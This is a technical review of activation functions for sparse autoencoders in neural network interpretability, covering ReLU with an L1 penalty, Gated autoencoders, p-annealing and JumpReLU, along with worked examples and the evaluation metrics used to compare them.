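# Activation functions for sparse autoencoders: ReLU, TopK and sparsemax attention compared

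## What a sparse autoencoder computes and how it is judged

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to help researchers interpret a larger one, such as a language model or an image classifier. At any given layer, the larger network represents its input as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The autoencoder takes that vector and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer, called a latent. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, meaning a property that the larger network represents, such as "this text is in French". A person could then tell from the few active latents which concepts the network represents in a given input. Many papers use "feature" for both latents and concepts.

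The activation function determines which latents are active on an input. ReLU, the standard early choice, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Later designs give each latent a learned threshold, keep a fixed number of latents (TopK), predict how many to keep, or give a few latents values that sum to one (sparsemax). The choice affects how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original and which concepts the latents represent.

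### Why single neurons are hard to read

A network's own neurons are hard to interpret directly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons in an image model that fire for both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron responds slightly to many concepts.

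*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a very small network that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

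The pentagon arrangement causes interference between concepts. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So if one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction comes out at 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Subtracting a small offset and then setting negative values to zero removes this false reading. But if both neighbours of an absent concept are present, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is hard to tell from a real one. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when concepts are rare enough that few of them occur at once. Larger spaces have room for many more concepts, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

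The zeroing step helps separate rare concepts that share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest possible case, two rare concepts sharing a single dimension. Suppose one concept pushes the value on that dimension up and the other pushes it down. ReLU applied to the value recovers the first concept, and ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. The method fails only when both are present. As the concepts get rarer, the unexplained share of their variance goes to zero, whereas a purely linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained, however rare they are.

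Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because a network could keep all its concepts perpendicular but rotate them away from the neuron axes, and every neuron would still look mixed. The toy picture also oversimplifies interference. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that when concepts tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap helps instead of adding noise.

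### The encoder, the activation function and the decoder

If this picture is roughly right, a language model's activation vector at the word "Canada" should be a sum of directions for things like "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (example from *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The task is to find those directions, and how strongly each one is present, from a large set of activation vectors alone.

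Neuroscience and signal processing have a long-standing version of this problem, sparse coding: find a dictionary such that a few of its entries, suitably weighted, add up to each data point. The classical methods run a separate search for the weights of every data point, which is too slow for the volume of data that comes out of a language model. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single layer that computes the weights in one pass:

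$$s = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = \sigma(s)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, a vector of $d$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and there are usually many more latents than $d$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used up to 16 million on GPT-4. Multiplying each row by the input gives that latent's score, one entry of $s$. The activation function $\sigma$ turns the scores into activation values $z$, most of which should be zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary, and each of its columns is one latent's direction. The rebuilt input $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these columns, weighted by $z$, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$.

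Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small. Most of $z$ must also be kept at zero. The ReLU version does this by adding a penalty on the sum of the activation values, called the L1 penalty, while some other designs build sparsity into $\sigma$ itself.

The linear parts are nearly the same across designs, and most of the designs compared here differ in $\sigma$. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference geometrically. Many activation functions move the vector of scores to the nearest point of some allowed set. For ReLU, the allowed set is every vector without a negative entry, so any number of entries may be positive.

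For example, an autoencoder with five latents might receive two different inputs, A and B. On input A, two scores are clearly higher than the rest, while on input B, four are about equally high.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | |
| A, after ReLU | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| B, scores | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.4 | |
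| B, after ReLU | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | 4 |

Plain ReLU leaves four latents active on both A and B. On A, the top two account for 84% of the total activation, and the 0.1 could easily be interference of the kind in the pentagon example. On B, the top two account for only 56%, and there is no obvious cutoff. To treat A and B differently, an activation function must use more than the sign of each score.

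### Two things "sparse" can mean

L0 is the number of latents active on a given input, and papers usually report its average over many inputs. A separate measure, calculated for each latent, is the share of inputs on which that latent fires.

The average L0 equals the sum of all the firing rates, because both count the same activations. With 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 80, the average latent fires on 0.5% of inputs. Individual latents can still differ greatly from this average. A dictionary in which 80 latents fire on every input and the other 15,920 never fire would also have an L0 of 80, but it would be useless for interpreting a network.

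An activation function can control either count. Keeping the two highest scores fixes the row count at two active latents on both A and B, but each latent's firing rate can vary. Keeping only scores above 0.2 acts on the columns, and leaves three latents active on A and four on B. Raising the threshold for one latent shrinks the region of input space in which it is active (its receptive field) and so lowers its firing rate, but the number of latents active on any one input can still vary. Two papers that both call their latents sparse may mean different counts.

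Latents that never or almost never become active are called dead. The cut-off is a convention. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), while Barez and colleagues mention a firing rate below 0.01% as a possible cut-off. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

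### Measuring the reconstruction

The simplest measure is the squared error between the input and its rebuilt version. Raw values depend on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide by the error of a trivial baseline that always outputs the average input $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{normalised squared error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A normalised error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than the baseline. Variance explained is one minus the normalised error, so an error of 0.2 means that the autoencoder explains 80% of the variance.

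Squared error treats all parts of the vector alike, and a small part may matter a great deal to what the network does next. For language models there is a more direct test. Run the model, swap the activation vector for its reconstruction midway, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. The prediction error here is the cross-entropy loss, and the rise in that loss is the cost of the swap. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used benchmark suite, report it as loss recovered:

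$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the whole vector. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the difference between the first two.

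Scores that use zeroed activations as the baseline can make a reconstruction seem better than it is, because zeroing damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this kind of measure, but Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The increase in loss, or its equivalent in compute, is a less misleading measure.

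### Measuring the concepts

An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well without learning meaningful latents. With unlimited latents, it could assign one to every possible input and reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent, but those latents would explain nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that even among ordinary dictionaries, a wrong one can reconstruct inputs better than the correct one when L0 is too low. Researchers therefore also test directly whether latents match concepts.

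**F1 against a label** treats the latent as a detector. Precision is the share of its firings that occur on inputs with the label, recall is the share of labelled inputs on which it fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If a latent fires on 100 inputs, 80 of which have the label, and 160 inputs have the label in total, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. On artificial data, researchers can compute F1 for every latent because they know the true concepts.

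**Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from only $k$ latents. These are the latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. High accuracy at $k=1$ means that a single latent comes close to capturing the concept. The SAEBench version has 35 such tasks.

**Absorption.** A latent for "starts with S" may fire on 95% of the words that start with S but not on "short", because a latent specific to "short" also represents its first letter. Training favors this because it uses one active latent instead of two. The absorption score is the share of the general concept that such specific latents represent in place of the general one, averaged over test words. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus this score, so that higher is better.

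**Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained, for example, to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor is male and every nurse female. The classifier will partly learn gender. Evaluators then set the few latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. If this raises its accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained properly on profession reaches 95%, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.6.

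**Targeted probe perturbation** trains one classifier per class, such as accountants, architects and dentists, then zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's classifier minus the average accuracy lost by the others, taken over all the classes. It is high when different concepts use different latents.

The **monosemanticity score** measures how close a latent comes to responding to only one concept. For image models, it is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured by a separate image network, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* checked the score against people's judgments by asking them to pick the more uniform of two sets of images. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, and 93.5% of the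 time when the two sets' scores were far apart. The score covers only the inputs on which a latent fires, so unlike F1, it does not penalize the latent for missing other examples of the concept.

SAEBench also includes automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent in words and a judge uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Its RAVEL test edits latents to change one fact in a model and checks whether related facts stay the same. For example, an edit might change the country Paris is in to Japan, while the language spoken there should remain French.

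Chanin (2026) audited most of the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found problems with two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. When Chanin evaluated the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, targeted probe perturbation with 50 zeroed latents varied by 23% of its mean, compared with 0.3% for sparse probing with five latents. With 500 zeroed latents, scores on both measures got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. A newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets was the most reliable of the concept measures, but it still could not reliably distinguish close variants of one design. Better statistics will not fix a further problem. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting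 points scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

Squared error separated autoencoders more cleanly than any of the concept measures did. This makes activation functions harder to compare, because the most precise measure is also the one least tied to concepts. For single runs, Chanin puts the smallest difference worth believing at about 0.01 for sparse probing with five latents and about 0.08 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, where the average score was only 0.09.

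## ReLU with an L1 penalty

Plain ReLU left four of the five latents active on both example inputs. In a full-sized dictionary the same rule can leave thousands active, because ReLU removes only negative scores, and nothing in the reconstruction error pushes more scores below zero. An extra active latent usually improves the reconstruction a little. The first sparse autoencoders for language models therefore kept ReLU and added a second term, the L1 penalty, to the loss that training minimises:

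$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The sum runs over the activation values of all the latents, and each unit of activation adds λ to the loss. At λ = 0, the loss is just the reconstruction error. As λ rises, a latent has to reduce that error more to offset its penalty, so fewer latents stay active and the reconstruction gets worse.

Researchers would rather limit the number of active latents than their total activation. But training follows the slope of the loss, and a count has no useful slope because it stays flat until a latent switches on or off, then jumps. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that minimising the count exactly is also NP-hard, so they describe L1 as a tractable substitute. L1 still produces exact zeros, because it pulls an activation value towards zero with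 the same strength however small the value is. A penalty on squared values would weaken as the values shrank and leave many small nonzero ones.

Halving every activation value and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

### The first language-model autoencoders

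Two groups published this design for language models in the autumn of 2023, both following an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To test what the penalty contributes, they had the model finish sentences such as one in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone. They then copied in latent values from a sentence with a different name, a few latents at a time, and measured how many it took for the model's predictions to match those for the other sentence.

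With the L1 penalty, moving the predictions toward the target took fewer edits than with principal components, a standard way of splitting data into directions. This advantage disappeared when the penalty's weight, λ, was set to 0. However, raising λ kept the predictions from getting as close to the target, because the reconstruction lost more of the original information.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of the researchers scored neurons and latents out of 14 for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, which the rater judged separately at different levels of activation.

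That dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest one, with λ = 0.004, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues treat such percentages as overestimates.

One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. ReLU lets through any score above zero, however weak, so an L1-trained autoencoder can have many faint activations that are hard to interpret.

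### Shrinkage

The penalty also distorts the activations that it leaves in place. Take a single latent with a direction of length one, and an input that contains this direction at strength $a$. If the latent's activation value is $z$, the squared error is $(a-z)^2$, and the loss is

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, which is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

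If $a$ is below λ/2, the formula gives a negative number. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so the best possible value is zero. The penalty therefore sets weak latents to zero, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from every latent that stays active, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives an example with λ = 1 and a true strength of 1. An activation of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but the loss is lowest at 1/2.

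This operation has long been called soft thresholding in signal processing. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) prove in *AbsTopK* that a ReLU shifted down by a constant is the exact solution for an L1 penalty on non-negative values. Their constant is λ instead of λ/2 because they halve the squared error. In a trained autoencoder, the shift can be part of the encoder's offset $b_{\text{enc}}$, so the activation function remains an ordinary ReLU.

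Here is what λ = 0.4 does to the two example inputs, if the positive scores are the true strengths and the directions do not overlap:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| A, with penalty | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B, scores | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| B, with penalty | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.9 |

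A loses 28% of its positive total, and B loses 47% without becoming any sparser. Every active latent shrinks by the same 0.2, which is a sixth of A's strongest activation but more than half of B's weakest.

The effect also appears in real autoencoders. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained one on each layer of Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original vectors. Some of that gap would exist even without shrinkage, because any imperfect reconstruction without systematic bias is shorter than its input on average, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues note. By their formula, an unbiased reconstruction whose squared error is 20% of the input's squared length would be about 89% of the input's length. They therefore use a different measure, γ, which is 1 when no overall rescaling would improve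 the reconstructions and below 1 when they are too small. For ReLU autoencoders, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

The simplest fix comes after training. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent an adjustable scale factor, froze the encoder, and trained the scale factors and the decoder without the penalty. This lowered the squared error by 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Training only the scale factors lowered the error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap. When they also trained the encoder, sparsity collapsed.

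In the Pythia experiment, latents that fired often needed larger corrections. The one-latent derivation does not account for this, because the shrinkage it gives does not depend on how often a latent fires. Wright and Sharkey conclude that the penalty mostly suppresses latents with frequent but weak activations.

### Steering the number of active latents

An L1-trained autoencoder uses different numbers of latents on different inputs, because each latent is compared with the cutoff separately. In the example, three stay active on A and four on B. This is useful if some inputs contain more concepts than others. However, λ sets only the strength of the penalty, and the resulting average L0 becomes clear only during training.

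L0 can change steeply with λ. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports results for ReLU autoencoders trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection, with two values of λ. The average L0 was 6.75 at λ = 0.1 and 150.69 at λ = 0.01, so a tenfold cut in λ raised L0 about 22-fold. Getting an L0 of 32 would mean trying values in between.

The same value of λ may also have a quite different effect in different papers. Wright and Sharkey divide the squared error by the number of dimensions $d$, so the penalty subtracts λ$d$/2 from each latent. With their λ of 0.002 and 512 dimensions, that is about 0.51. Without the division, the penalty would subtract 0.001.

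In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid choosing λ by trial and error. They use a controller that adjusts λ during training until the average L0 reaches a target. A different target still requires another training run, and the number of active latents can still vary between inputs.

### Gated autoencoders

An encoder has two jobs: to detect which latents are active and to estimate how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that only the first job needs a penalty. Their Gated autoencoder therefore computes two scores for each latent, a gate score $g_i$ and a magnitude score $m_i$:

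$$z_i = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate scores. If the gate's threshold were 0.2 in the example, A would become (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) and B would keep all four values unchanged.

The gate is an on/off switch with no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error cannot train it, and the penalty alone would push all the gate scores down. The designers therefore added a third loss term that measures how well the positive gate scores reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps the gate scores, which the penalty shrinks, from influencing the dictionary. Unfreezing it made results worse. The two scores for each latent share one encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the encoder stays almost as small as before.

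The researchers tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated autoencoder takes up to 1.5 times as much computation to train, so they gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated version still recovered more of the loss at a given L0 at every site tested, and at many sites it needed half as many active latents to recover the same amount. Its γ was close to 1.

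Removing shrinkage accounted for little of the gain. The researchers tested this by freezing a trained ReLU autoencoder and learning only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated version, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also led the original autoencoder to worse directions. A worse dictionary, unlike a bias in the values, is not easy to correct after training.

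Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that deleting the many faint activations of a ReLU autoencoder after training could close part of the gap in L0. They also did not show that gated latents are easier to understand. Human raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from, scoring them 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

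### Penalties closer to a count

Another repair keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the penalty. L1 charges for total activation, so at λ = 0.4 input A costs 1.0 before any shrinkage and B costs 0.68, even though both have four active latents. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues replace the sum of the activation values with a sum of their powers:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i^{\,p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, the sum approaches the number of positive values. At $p = 0.2$, the sums for A and B are nearly equal, at about 3.43 and 3.37. Most of the penalty now comes from switching a latent on. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.63, and raising it to 1.2 adds only 0.41, so the penalty shrinks strong activations much less.

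Low values of $p$ make training harder because the loss then has many poor solutions where training can get stuck. The p-annealing method starts at $p = 1$ and steadily lowers $p$ to 0.2, rescaling λ along the way to keep the overall strength of the penalty from jumping.

Researchers tested p-annealing on two language models trained on lists of chess and Othello moves. Unlike ordinary text, board games have properties that researchers can specify exactly, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, they found the latent with the best F1, and they called the average of these scores coverage. The method consistently beat a constant L1 penalty. Its coverage was comparable to Gated autoencoders', and it reduced shrinkage by a similar amount without their extra computation, though Gated autoencoders sometimes recovered more of the loss.

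With both repairs, the autoencoders still scored well below linear classifiers trained directly on the labels. Across all the designs, the best coverage of piece positions was 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while the classifiers reached 0.98 and 0.99. The models therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders rarely represented it with a dedicated latent.

### Where these designs stand now

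ReLU with an L1 penalty is now used mainly as a baseline. In SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues treat it as the original design and the six others they tested, including Gated autoencoders and p-annealing, as attempts to improve on it. It performs much worse than newer designs. In one comparison in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), TopK had a squared error of 2.50 with 40 active latents, while ReLU had an error of 2.60 even with 122.

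The repairs have since become less common in comparisons. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) still used Gated autoencoders as a main baseline for JumpReLU. One version kept the original L1 penalty and needed periodic restarts of dead latents to train well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compared ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a variant of BatchTopK, but not Gated autoencoders or p-annealing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe JumpReLU and BatchTopK as nearly equivalent and state of the art. JumpReLU keeps the gate in another form, because a Gated autoencoder's two scores share a direction, so it computes the same function as a single encoder with a separate threshold for each latent.

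## JumpReLU and a learned threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU autoencoder has an ordinary encoder plus one extra learned number for each latent, its threshold $\theta_i$. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a lowered encoder offset, the threshold removes weak false readings without shrinking the strong ones. Erichson and colleagues named JumpReLU in 2019, while working on defending neural networks against inputs designed to fool them. In 2024, *Jumping Ahead* applied it to language-model autoencoders and presented a practical way to train the thresholds. The paper came from a Google DeepMind team that included several of the designers of Gated autoencoders.

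### Why counting gives a clean cut

The training loss charges for the number of active latents instead of their total activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda L_0(x)$$

Here $L_0(x)$ is the number of latents active on the input $x$. Take again a single latent whose direction is present in the input at strength $a$. If the latent stays off, the squared error is $a^2$ and there is no penalty. If it switches on, the penalty is λ whatever its activation value, so the best value is $z = a$, which leaves no error. Switching on is therefore worthwhile whenever

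$$a^2 > \lambda$$

The cut falls at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and everything above it keeps its full value. In signal processing this is hard thresholding, the counterpart of the soft thresholding that an L1 penalty produces. With λ = 0.04 the cut is at 0.2, the same place as with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
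| A, scores | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| A, L1 penalty | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A, L0 penalty | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| B, scores | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| B, L1 penalty | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B, L0 penalty | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.7 |

Both penalties leave the same latents active, three on A and four on B, but only the L1 penalty shrinks their activations. Halving the activations and doubling the directions lowers the L1 penalty but not the L0 penalty, because the number of active latents stays the same.

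In this simple case every latent would end up with the same threshold. In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so the thresholds differ. *Jumping Ahead* shows that, in general, a threshold settles at the score where switching the latent on would reduce the squared error by λ on average. Suppose that, at the threshold, other active latents have already reconstructed a quarter of what the latent's score measures. Switching it on then reduces the error by only half of $\theta^2$, so with λ = 0.04 the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.28. Latents with more interference therefore have higher thresholds.

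### Training a threshold through the jump

Ordinary gradient training can't find these thresholds, because the loss for any one input has no useful slope with respect to them. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly. Raising a threshold from 0.20 to 0.21 switches the latent off only for inputs whose scores lie between those values. The effect on the average loss depends on how many such inputs there are and how much the loss on each one changes without the latent. Training can therefore use inputs with scores near the threshold to estimate the slope of the average loss.

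A straight-through estimator makes use of them. The autoencoder still applies the exact jump when it computes its output, but when training works backwards to find the slopes, it substitutes an invented slope near the jump:

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \begin{cases} -\theta_i/\varepsilon & \text{if } |s_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The count of active latents gets a similar slope, $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the same window. The width of the window, ε, is called the bandwidth. Putting the two together gives an estimated slope of the loss for a batch of $N$ inputs:

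$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{|s_i-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2} \left( 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda \right)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and the sum runs over the inputs inside the window. The first term in the bracket reflects the reconstruction error that a higher threshold would add, and λ is the penalty it would save.

Suppose the single latent with λ = 0.04 has a threshold of 0.2. For an input that scores just below that, the latent is off and the error along its direction is about 0.2, so the bracket is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, which pushes the threshold down. For an input that scores just above, the latent is on, the error is zero and the bracket is −0.04, which pushes the threshold up. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the threshold stays at 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the brackets would be −0.02 and −0.04, so both kinds of input would push the threshold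 up.

A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few inputs, while a wide one makes it biased because it includes inputs that a small change in the threshold would not affect. The DeepMind team settled on ε = 0.001, for inputs scaled to a mean squared length of one, and found that the shape of the window made little difference. Rajamanoharan, the paper's lead author, says that in a batch of 4,096, hardly any scores fall inside this window. Rajamanoharan suggests that training works anyway because the thresholds move so little at each step that the noise averages out, but suspects that the constant bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others.

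The right bandwidth and starting threshold depend on the scale of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to raise both from the original 0.001 to 1.0 for their synthetic benchmark.

In the original method, only the thresholds respond to the sparsity penalty. The encoder and decoder train purely to reconstruct the input. Sparsity is thus set separately for each latent, but a single λ determines how much each one must contribute, and the average L0 that results still has to be found by trial. Researchers who want a particular L0 can replace the penalty with

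$$\lambda \left( \frac{L_0(x)}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, autoencoders trained this way came close to their targets and reconstructed about as well at a given L0 as before.

### The tests on Gemma 2 9B

*Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK autoencoders at three depths of the model. At each depth, it used activations from the attention layer's output, the MLP layer's output and the residual stream, which is the running sum to which both layers add their outputs. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents, and training used 8 billion tokens.

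The main measure was the rise in the model's prediction loss. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated and at least as well as TopK, often slightly better. It also took less compute to train, because it doesn't need Gated's second loss for the gate or TopK's search for the highest scores. Few of its latents died, even without restarts, whereas the original Gated method used restarts and still had around 40% dead latents at the middle depth.

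The gains in reconstruction came with no clear change in interpretability. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders, presented in random order, answering yes, maybe or no to whether each was mostly monosemantic. The three designs received similar ratings. Automated interpretability scores on a much larger sample were slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but they varied far more between latents of the same design.

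The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods, which seems about right. All the published comparisons used one model, although preliminary runs on Pythia gave very similar results. The team did not test whether the latents were more useful for tasks such as controlling a model.

### Latents that fire very often

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, but a person looking at the active latents would see them more often than that share suggests. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 0.06% is about 79, and if each fired on 10% of tokens, about eight of them would be active on an average token.

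The L0 penalty does not discourage this, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in a March 2025 Google DeepMind research update. The penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' firing rates, so two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as two that fire on 19% and 1%.

They therefore added a term based on the square of each firing rate. In the example, the squares add up to 0.020 for the even pair and 0.036 for the uneven one. They scaled the term to affect mainly latents with firing rates above about 10%, without changing the rest of the distribution. On an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the term removed most of the very frequent latents. The reconstructions were slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared well with those of TopK and Gated autoencoders.

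The effect on interpretability was less clear. Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern when they averaged the scores over all latents equally. When they weighted each latent by how often it fired, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, although Gated autoencoders did best at low L0. They were still unsure that the new penalty was an improvement, because it might only split one frequent, uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. Some frequent latents may also represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet.

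An earlier comparison by Anthropic's interpretability team, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives some support to the second possibility. It reports that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce latents that activate very often, and that these latents are a problem at high L0. At low L0, the latents from these methods were at least comparable in quality to those from standard autoencoders.

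### Anthropic's training recipe

In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described how Anthropic trained its own JumpReLU autoencoders. The activation function is the same, but much of the training is different:

| | DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ for each active latent | λ times the tanh of four times the activation |
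| What the straight-through slope trains | Thresholds only | All parameters |
| Increase of λ to its full value | Over the first 10,000 steps | Over the whole of training |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Typical length of an input | 1 | $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Penalty on inactive latents | None | Very small |

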